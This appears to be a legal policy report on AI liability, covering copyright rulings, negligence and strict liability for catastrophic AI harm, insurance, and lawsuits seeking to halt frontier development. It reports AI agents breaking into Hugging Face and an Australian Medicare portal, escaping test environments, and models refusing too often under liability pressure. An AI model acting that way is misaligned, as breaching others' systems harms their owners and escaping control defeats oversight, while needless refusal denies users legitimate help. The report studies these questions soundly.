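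Chhabria's point reveals a gap in Wilf-Townsend's argument. A judge who finds infringement can award money and leave the companies to negotiate licences, without shutting the industry down. The payment in *Bartz* did not stop Anthropic from growing. Still, Chhabria's opinion did not require Meta to pay anything, and the clearest American ruling against fair use in AI training, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, was against a small legal research company that had already shut down. No American judge seems to have ruled that a frontier developer's training was itself unlawful.

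The US government has told the judge in the Times case that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. This lends some support to Wilf-Townsend's theory, since a government is more likely to intervene for an industry that much of the economy depends on. But a victory for OpenAI would not prove the theory, because the judge might simply agree with Alsup on the law. A ruling against OpenAI would be better evidence, and would count heavily against the theory. The judge could also split the question, as the Wikimedia Foundation suggested in October. It thinks training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. This is close to what the Advocate General advised in the *Like Company* case in Luxembourg.

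Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that judges could move faster. Alsup's ten months show that they can, and a federal judge acted quickly this year when Anthropic asked for an injunction against the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Delay can also hurt developers, because a hospital that doesn't know whether it will be liable for an AI system's mistakes may decide not to use one. The effect Wilf-Townsend describes is probably weaker in the injury cases, because adding parental controls or making a chatbot more cautious would be a small burden for OpenAI compared with giving up its training data. It would be stronger if a plaintiff asked a court to take a leading model off the market.

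### What developers changed

Several changes in developers' conduct can be linked to particular American cases.

| Developer | Change | Case | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pay $1.5 billion and destroy pirated copies of books | *Bartz* | Yes, under the settlement |
| Anthropic | Keep filters that stop Claude from reproducing song lyrics | *Concord v. Anthropic* | Yes, under a court-approved agreement |
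| OpenAI | Keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, May to September 2025 | *New York Times v. OpenAI* | Yes, by court order |
| OpenAI | Keep one user's account locked until 6 May 2026 and hand over his chat logs | Suit by an alleged stalking victim | Yes, by court order |
| OpenAI | Introduce parental controls, September 2025 | *Raine* | No |
| Character Technologies | Stop open-ended chats for users under 18, November 2025 | *Garcia* and similar suits | No |

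The two changes that did most for safety were voluntary, and nothing in these cases stops the companies from reversing them. It is also hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it was working on parental controls, which it launched about a month later. The timing suggests that the case at least made OpenAI move faster, but regulators were asking questions about chatbots and children in the same weeks. Character Technologies was also under pressure from legislators and regulators when it announced its restriction, but it had already lost its motion to dismiss and was facing a trial, so the litigation very likely mattered.

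The binding changes mostly concern copyright and evidence. The order that probably affected the most people required OpenAI to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations. The judge issued it to preserve possible evidence of copying, not to make ChatGPT safer, and the users whose conversations OpenAI had to store were not parties to the case.

Only the order to keep a user's account locked was meant to prevent an injury. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that she was in immediate danger from her former boyfriend, who she said would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days of her suit, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order mainly prevented the company from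 restoring it. She could ask for the order because she was the person under threat and could identify the account.

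## Can negligence and product liability govern the gravest AI risks?

The American chatbot cases mostly concern harm to one person or one family. The same law would apply if a model helped someone spread a deadly virus or shut down a power grid, because American tort law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Frontier AI developers therefore have this duty without any new statute. The duty is less certain to make them prevent a catastrophe, because courts award damages only after the harm and a company can pay only what it has.

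### From an accident to a duty

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of how this might work. A company's researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm, to find out whether it can. The worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines.

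The judge decides whether the company owed a duty. A duty should be easy to establish for the worm, because damage to other people's computers is a foreseeable result of careless testing. It is harder to establish if a criminal deliberately misuses a model the company has released. Some courts have refused to let shooting victims sue gun makers, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Those courts could treat AI developers the same way, though courts in other states might not.

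The jury then decides whether the company breached its duty by taking less than reasonable care. Jurors can consider whether the company broke a safety statute and what other developers do, but common practice isn't conclusive. In 1932 the federal judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges that sank in a storm because the tugs had no working radios on which to hear the forecast, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs.

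The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness caused the harm. If the company skipped a test, the plaintiff must show that the test would have revealed the flaw and that the company would have fixed it. Finally, the damage must be of a kind that negligence law compensates, which includes injuries and broken machines but usually not lost money or distress alone.

An appeals court could tell other developers which precaution the defendant failed to take, for instance by holding that a reasonable developer does not test malware on a computer with an internet connection. A jury's verdict would not identify the precaution, so until an appeals court does, other developers' lawyers have to work out what "reasonable care" means from industry practice and safety statutes.

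### Hand's test, and a company that cannot pay

Hand offered a more exact method in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The precaution is required when B is less than P × L. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

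Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.02%. The expected loss falls from $100 million to $20 million. Since this $80 million reduction exceeds the precaution's $50 million cost, a developer that omits the precaution is negligent.

Now suppose the developer has only $20 billion to lose. The precaution then cuts its own expected loss from $20 million to $4 million, saving it $16 million. A company that cared only about money would not spend $50 million to save $16 million, even if its lawyers were certain that a jury would find it negligent.

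Nobody can estimate these probabilities for a frontier model anywhere near this precisely. Jurors would also judge the risk after the disaster, when it would probably seem more likely than it had before. The $20 billion figure is low for the largest developers, but a company's market value overstates what victims could collect, because a disaster on this scale would probably destroy much of that value.

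### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage when companies understand a risk better than a regulator does, because it lets them choose the precautions. Frontier developers know more about their models than any government. But they don't understand the worst risks well, and unless they expect to pay for the harm, they have no financial reason to use what they know.

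A company's inability to pay damages is a reason to prefer regulation to liability, as the worked example shows. A regulator can require the $50 million precaution no matter how little the company owns.

The case for regulation is also stronger when those responsible for harm might escape a lawsuit. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen using AI may never learn that AI was involved. Tracing an epidemic to a conversation with a model could be even harder, especially if anyone can download the model and run it in private. An attack by a developer's own agent should be easier to trace, because the developer can keep logs.

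Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. This advantage matters less for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so supervising them would be cheap compared with the harm it might prevent.

Overall, Shavell's factors support liability for many everyday injuries and regulation for catastrophes, though he thought society should often use both. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar view of frontier AI. They would probably choose regulation if they had to choose one, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and supplement it afterwards.

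### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Most legal scholars who write about AI want liability stricter than negligence. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they were mostly thinking of narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and that negligence fits general-purpose models better because it applies to almost any kind of careless conduct.

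His main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but earn only part of the benefit. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victim. This would give it good reason to make the model less helpful, for example by having it refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Under negligence, the developer pays only if offering that ability was unreasonable.

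Strict liability could instead apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that judges could decide which abilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid without help is clearly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated software is useful to both attackers and defenders. Judges have also generally refused to extend this kind of strict liability from the people who use dangerous things to the companies that sell them. Legislators could avoid that second problem by naming the abilities in a statute.

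Negligence also gives a company that might go bankrupt somewhat more reason to be careful. Under strict liability, the developer with $20 billion pays after a disaster whether or not it took the precaution, so the precaution cuts its expected liability by only $16 million. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution removes the full $20 million. That still doesn't justify spending $50 million, but if the precaution cost $18 million, the company would take it under negligence and skip it under strict liability. The advantage is fairly small, and it depends on juries recognising reasonable care.

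Product liability has a different weakness. It covers only products that a company sells or distributes. It would not apply if an employee stole a model, or if a developer carelessly gave a dangerous one to an outside tester. It also would not apply to models that a developer uses only internally, such as the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face. The EU's new product liability rules have much the same gap.

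Judges in product cases also tend to focus on what buyers expect. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. That test left out the people who died, who were not farmers. It would also leave out the victims of an AI-assisted attack if judges considered only what the model's users wanted from it.

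Some scholars would make developers vicariously liable for their models, as employers are for their employees. Judges would then have to decide whether the model had behaved reasonably. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made the answer up, a judge might call the model negligent. But if it took the answer from an unreliable database that the developer had supplied, the model may have done nothing unreasonable, even though the developer is at least as much to blame. Ramakrishnan would instead ask whether the developer took enough care.

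His best argument is that theft, internal use and careless testing are among the more likely routes to a catastrophe, and negligence is the only one of these four kinds of liability that clearly covers all three.

### Malfunctions as evidence

Ramakrishnan thinks judges need to change negligence law in two ways. The first is his malfunction doctrine. If a plaintiff proves that a model behaved in a clearly faulty way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

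Judges already reason like this about some accidents. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He did not have to show how the warehouse had been careless, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows without carelessness. The same reasoning would help people who sue AI developers, because independent experts are hard to find. Many experts used to work for the developers, and some probably still own shares in them.

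A malfunction could mean behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, that violates a clear public expectation of safety, or that violates the developer's own intentions for the model. The choice among these definitions matters for the gravest risks. A model that breaks into a bank on its own initiative has malfunctioned under all of them, but one that helps a terrorist may have done what its user asked, so the victims might have to show that the developer had meant it to refuse.

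The second change would fill a gap in the duty of care. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer usually has no negligence claim, because the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be fraud or another serious wrong if a human did them. Other developers could understand that duty before being sued themselves. No court seems to have adopted either proposal yet.

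### Why liability may discourage safety testing

Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan doesn't think tort law is enough. His greatest concern is that liability discourages developers from investigating what their models might do. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that the company knew, and a plaintiff can use them to seek punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive not to look, but regulators can order them to test and report. American frontier developers have much weaker obligations, and governments depend on them for most of what is known about these risks.

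Strict liability would not remove a company's incentive to avoid testing its models for dangers. Evidence of recklessness would still expose the company to punitive damages, and any test showing that a model can cause harm would help plaintiffs prove causation.

The argument rests mainly on incentives and on experience with toxic substances, and AI developers still disclose some dangers. In June 2026, for instance, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But companies have published such findings while few people were suing them, and they may publish less if plaintiffs start to win.

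Ramakrishnan's other concern is bankruptcy. A company facing a ruinous claim has little more to lose, so it might gamble on building a more powerful model quickly in the hope of earning enough to survive. Legislators could reduce these problems by imposing extra damages when a developer failed to look for a harm or hid it, or by making directors personally liable if they had not hired independent auditors. He thinks such measures are worth exploring but unlikely to be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks beforehand, under independent supervision.

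In September 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote a Wall Street Journal article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He argued that detailed regulation might be premature, because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says that the understanding is still poor but that the capabilities "are now emerging". His view has changed less than the headline suggests, since he and his co-authors had already ranked regulation above tort law in May 2024. He seems to have changed his mind mostly about how urgent regulation is.

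### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, wants tort law to be the main way of governing AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he writes that if a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour has to pay however careful they were, and he thinks the same rule should apply to frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, he argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people.

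Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar proposal, comparing advanced AI to blasting and nuclear waste, which remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. That limit answers part of Ramakrishnan's objection, since a developer would not have to pay every time a beginner misused a programming lesson.

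Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a developer can be negligent when no known precaution could have prevented its model's behaviour. Weil argues that the developer would escape liability, because jurors look for a missing precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan is probably right about the law, but a judge might hesitate to say that a developer should not have released a product with hundreds of millions of users.

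Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about causation. Weil thinks plaintiffs will struggle to prove that more testing would have prevented an injury, because nobody can trace how a model produces its answers. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, as they did for workers with asbestos-related cancers.

To account for AI's positive side effects, Weil would subsidise useful AI development and leave developers strictly liable for harm. Ramakrishnan convincingly replies that a general subsidy would not change what a developer gains or loses from allowing a particular kind of answer, so the model would still refuse too often.

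Neither ordinary negligence nor strict liability provides enough deterrence for harms that nobody could pay for. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil says these range from damages beyond the means of any company or insurer to human extinction. He proposes punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a developer ran a 1 in 100,000 risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million, and the same fault had a 10% chance of causing a small accident first. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages for the small accident, the developer's expected punitive damages would be $100 million, the same amount it would expect to pay for the catastrophe if it had the money.

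This proposal is clever, and it is the only one here that would make a developer pay in advance for a disaster it could not survive. It would also let legislators act before they agree on how dangerous AI is. A developer that thinks its model is safe should expect to pay little, which *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) counts as an advantage. But the same disagreement would arise in court, where someone would have to estimate a probability like the 1 in 100,000.

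The law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an essay setting out Weil's framework, concedes that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Legislators would probably have to authorise such awards.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil accepted this possibility in a reply to a reader of the essay, and would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, he adds that the method works poorly for risks that are unlikely to produce small accidents first. It would also be unfair for a court to make one developer pay damages because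 its progress had led competitors to take less care.

### What insurers can add

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay claims. It might also make developers safer, if insurers inspected them and charged careless companies more. But insurance can also create moral hazard, because a company that won't bear the whole loss has less reason to prevent it.

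Insurers have sometimes improved safety considerably. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models and publishes the results, which gives manufacturers a reason to compete on safety. In other industries, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged them to hide information and treat safety requirements as a formality.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that experience with cybersecurity is a reason not to rely on liability or insurance for AI safety. Companies have faced lawsuits over data breaches for years, and many carry cyber insurance, yet serious breaches remain common. Some of the reasons apply to AI as well. The technology changes quickly, attackers adapt, and it is hard to prove which precautions work.

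In an earlier study with Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), they interviewed lawyers, insurers and technical investigators who deal with breaches. Lawyers often ran the investigations and told the investigators not to put their findings or recommendations in writing, in case plaintiffs obtained them. Insurers frequently helped choose those lawyers. This is good evidence for Ramakrishnan's concern, because it shows companies learning less from an accident for fear of being sued over it.

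Cyber insurers became stricter when ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, and many began to require a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. They could do this because they had paid thousands of claims and could see how attackers had got in. An insurer of catastrophic AI risk would have no such record, and might collect premiums for years without learning whether it had priced the risk correctly.

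Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more optimistic. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. He concludes that insurers can do the most good where customers and competition put little pressure on a company to be safe, which is often true of catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He doesn't expect insurers to play this role in AI without government help. He thinks a broad requirement to insure everyday AI risks would do little. He would instead require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then have a reason to insist on inspections, because it would share the cost of the others' accidents. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

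A government that adopted this plan would have to decide which developers and risks to include and how much insurance to require. Those decisions are a form of regulation before harm occurs, although the insurer would choose most of the safety measures.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the technology news site Information Age. Several of the doctrines above would apply here, and most would fail for the same reason.

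Carelessness might be relatively easy to prove. Breaking into a government computer would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, so the breach fits Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine well. Yao explains in *Acting with AI* (2026) that a recent California law would prevent OpenAI from defending itself simply by saying that the agent had acted autonomously. If a customer had given the agent a harmless task, Yao would compare the agent to an employee who leaves their work to pursue their own business. An employer is normally not liable for what the employee does then, so the comparison would shift attention from the customer to OpenAI.

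The Australian government is the obvious plaintiff. Its likely losses are the costs of investigating the breach and securing the portal. Ramakrishnan discusses an almost identical hypothetical, in which a model repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, and the owner has to spend money on protection. He concludes that American tort law currently offers the owner no compensation. California's highest court held in 2003 that Intel could not sue a former employee for trespass over mass emails that neither damaged nor slowed its computers.

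The federal hacking statute lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion. But it targets people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission, and it excludes claims over negligently designed software. OpenAI would argue that nobody at the company meant to enter the portal. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges could fill this gap by borrowing from the statute to create a new duty of care.

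An Australian court might be more receptive. In 1999 the High Court allowed potato growers to recover purely financial losses from a company that had supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm, partly because the growers could not have protected themselves. A government that runs its own portal would find it harder to argue that it could not have protected itself.

Patients could sue only if the agent had reached information about them. Australian negligence law generally requires a recognised psychiatric illness, so worry about a leaked medical history would not be enough. Since June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy without proving damage, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. A patient would probably have to show that OpenAI knew its agents might do something like this and let them run anyway. Internal test results could prove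 that, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that OpenAI not run the tests.

Product liability offers even less. The government was not OpenAI's customer, nothing broke, and if OpenAI was using the agent internally, it had not distributed a product.

Weil designed his punitive damages for near misses of this kind. But American courts generally award punitive damages only to a plaintiff who has proved a loss that the law compensates, which is the hardest thing to prove here. The extra damages Ramakrishnan suggests for undisclosed incidents have the same limitation, because a plaintiff would first have to win. For about three months, the Australian government could not have sued anyone, because it did not know about the breach.

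## Can anyone sue before an AI disaster happens?

Damages for an AI disaster would come too late for many of its victims, so several plaintiffs have asked American courts to order precautions in advance. A federal judge dismissed one request in 2025, and others were pending in state courts in November 2026. No court seems to have stopped a developer from building a model because of what the model might do. European courts have been more willing to act on future harm, at least in climate cases.

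### Federal courts and harm that has not happened

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, a US surveillance law. They thought American agencies were probably intercepting their exchanges with contacts abroad, and some had started flying to meet people in person. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they had no standing to sue. A threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and this one depended on guesses about whom the agencies would target and what a special court would approve. Paying for the flights did not give them standing either, because plaintiffs cannot create it by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. When the EU's judges later examined the same law in *Schrems II*, Max Schrems did not have to prove that anyone had read his data.

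The Supreme Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of injury in some cases, without saying how large the risk must be. A plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe still has to defend a long chain of guesses that the developer will train a dangerous model, that its safeguards will fail, and that the resulting disaster will injure that plaintiff.

Ripeness is a related obstacle. Federal judges do not decide disputes that depend on events that may never happen, or may happen differently than the plaintiff expects. A court could dismiss a suit over an unfinished model as unripe, since nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do or what safeguards it will have.

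A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed an AI safety suit for lack of standing in September 2025. Hunt, a Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate, had sued to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. According to the case summary in midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Hunt claimed a personal stake based on expertise in AI safety. The judge disagreed, but gave Hunt three weeks to rewrite four of the five claims, including public nuisance and negligent design.

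In 2008, two men asked the same court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. An appeals court held in 2010 that "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury. An AI plaintiff would have better facts, because physicists overwhelmingly considered the collider safe, whereas the heads of several AI companies say their own technology could be catastrophic, but the legal rule is the same. Lawyers were sceptical when Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* took up the question in September 2026.

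### Why the newest suits are in state courts

State courts have their own rules on standing, and a state attorney general generally does not have to show a personal injury. On 28 September 2026, Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a Highlands County judge for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The injunction would also bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). A federal judge had returned the case to state court earlier that month, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026).

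Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The eight states that sued OpenAI in October are also asking for limits on development, which would bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge would have trouble writing that order, because an injunction has to tell the defendant fairly precisely what it may not do.

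OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, but it had announced the pause before Florida's motion became public, so Florida can't take credit for it (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The pause may make an injunction harder to get, since OpenAI can argue that nothing urgent is left to prevent. Florida can reply that OpenAI can resume training whenever it chooses.

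On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want a judge to forbid the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the most advanced ones they had on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable AI, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*.

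The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that are unfair or break another law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint describes five practices as unlawful. Two involve development: recursive self-improvement, and work towards AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general. The other three involve deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

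A private plaintiff can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the harms these models threaten, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That argument would probably fail in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot gain standing simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. But California's highest court decided in 2023 that diverted staff time can count as a loss under the state law, if the organisation was pursuing an existing mission and not just preparing to sue. This difference is a good reason to sue in San Francisco's state court. If the companies moved the case to federal court and the groups lacked standing there, the federal judge would normally have to send it back.

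Even if the groups have standing, California judges can refuse an injunction under this law if it would make them do a regulator's job. Here someone would have to decide whether each new model was "more capable" than the ones that existed on 12 November, and no official measure of that exists. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems increasingly persuasive but thinks the case for this injunction is much harder to make. That criticism seems right, as does his point that the complaint tends to treat an incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it.

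Developers that slow down together may also face lawsuits. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

### What a judge would need to find

The Supreme Court set out the federal test for a preliminary injunction in 2008, in a dispute over whether navy sonar harmed whales. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The balance of hardships and the public interest must also favour an injunction. The Court held that the lower courts had been too lenient in requiring only a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

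The federal test for an injunction requires that irreparable harm be likely, which is a serious problem for anyone suing to prevent a catastrophe. Human extinction would be irreparable, but a 1% chance of it is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. Learned Hand's test for negligence multiplies the probability of a loss by its size, so a small chance of an enormous loss can justify an expensive precaution. The injunction test does not multiply the two.

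State rules can be easier to meet. California judges accept a weaker chance of winning if the balance of harms strongly favors the plaintiff. Florida courts have often presumed irreparable harm when the government is enforcing a statute, so the state may have an easier task than a private plaintiff.

Florida and the San Francisco groups also allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as clean water or passable roads. The doctrine is attractive because judges usually respond to a nuisance by ordering an end to it, sometimes before it has injured anyone. But courts disagree about whether it covers products. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint inside homes because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous, and required them to pay into a fund for removing it. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court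 threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought nuisance law should not regulate the sale of lawful products.

The lead paint ruling is more relevant for a case in San Francisco. But the paint was already on the walls, where children could swallow it, while the groups want to stop models that do not exist yet. Their better evidence is what existing models have done, especially OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. That evidence could support an order about how companies test their agents, a much smaller demand than a freeze on development.

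### Can a company's own warnings be used against it?

The plaintiffs quote the defendants at length. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Florida also argues in its motion that OpenAI has in effect endorsed the injunction, because its leaders have called for government limits.

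These statements would help the plaintiff in a negligence case, because a company would struggle to argue that a disaster was unforeseeable after its chief executive had predicted it in an interview.

Foreseeability does not give anyone standing. It concerns what the company should have guarded against, whereas standing requires that this plaintiff face an injury that is close enough and that a court order would probably prevent. Amodei's one-in-four estimate is large enough that it could help to show a "substantial risk", but it covers AI's future as a whole rather than any particular company, model or year, so a judge could not easily use it to decide whether OpenAI's next model threatens a resident of Hawaii.

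If the tactic succeeds, it may also have an unfortunate side effect, because executives' lawyers will tell them to stop talking about the risks.

### Climate cases in Europe

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. Dutch law lets a foundation go to court to protect the interests of others, so Urgenda did not need to find someone whom climate change had already harmed. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

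The legal basis was the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life in Article 2 and private and family life in Article 8. A state must act against a "real and immediate" risk to either. The Dutch judges took nearly the opposite view to *Clapper*, holding that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if it will take decades to materialise.

The judges relied on evidence from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line. A 2007 IPCC report indicated that developed countries had to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of limiting warming to two degrees. Governments had repeated that range at UN conferences, and the Dutch government did not dispute the science. The judges chose 25%, the bottom of the range. The Netherlands narrowly met the target, partly because the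 pandemic reduced emissions.

In *Juliana v. United States*, a suit by 21 young people, an American appeals court considered much the same scientific evidence. It accepted in 2020 that climate change was injuring some of the plaintiffs, but held that judges had no power to order and supervise a national plan to reduce emissions. American plaintiffs can therefore lose even when nobody disputes the danger.

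In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women sued Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8. The judges relied on IPCC reports and on evidence that heatwaves are particularly dangerous for older women. Switzerland had missed its own 2020 emissions target and had never calculated how much it could still emit. The judges left the choice of measures to Switzerland and did not order a specific cut. They rejected the claims of four individual women because none had shown a sufficiently severe personal risk. But they let the association sue under a special rule, which they justified by the particular nature of climate change, so a group worried about AI cannot count on that rule.

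*Milieudefensie v. Shell* is the closest comparison for AI, because the defendant was a company. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions to 45% below their 2019 level by 2030, including emissions from customers burning its fuel. The judges based the order on the unwritten duty of care in Dutch tort law, which they interpreted using human rights and climate science.

An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024, although it agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. Shell already planned sufficient cuts in emissions from its own operations, so no breach was imminent. The judges found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company must cut its customers' emissions. They also thought that if Shell sold less fuel, other companies would sell it instead. Milieudefensie, the environmental group behind the case, appealed in February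 2025, and the Dutch Supreme Court does not seem to have ruled yet.

### What an AI claimant would need instead

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. Roughly a hundred experts write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of some thirty governments. It reviews the evidence on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, but it also records that experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and it does not recommend limits that a judge could adopt.

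Full consensus may not be necessary. When Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about the Large Hadron Collider in 2010, it held that the complainant had to explain coherently how the feared damage could come about, however large that damage might be. Someone suing over AI could give a much better explanation by pointing to agents that have already escaped from test environments and attacked other people's computers.

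A measurable standard would be harder to find. Emissions are measured in tonnes, so a judge can order a 25% cut and check the result. A standard for AI could set a maximum failure rate in a specified test, or a level of skill at designing pathogens above which a developer may not release a model without certain protections. Developers have written such thresholds into their safety policies, but the thresholds differ between companies, and each company can change its own. Milieudefensie's claim over the emissions of Shell's customers failed partly because there was no agreed percentage by which Shell had to cut them, even though climate risk can be measured far better than the risk from AI.

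The claimant would also have to show that stopping one developer would help. OpenAI could argue, as Shell did, that competitors would supply whatever it stopped supplying. In *Urgenda*, the judges rejected a similar argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. They reasoned that every country has to do its part. That reasoning fits governments, which have made promises to each other, better than it fits rival companies.

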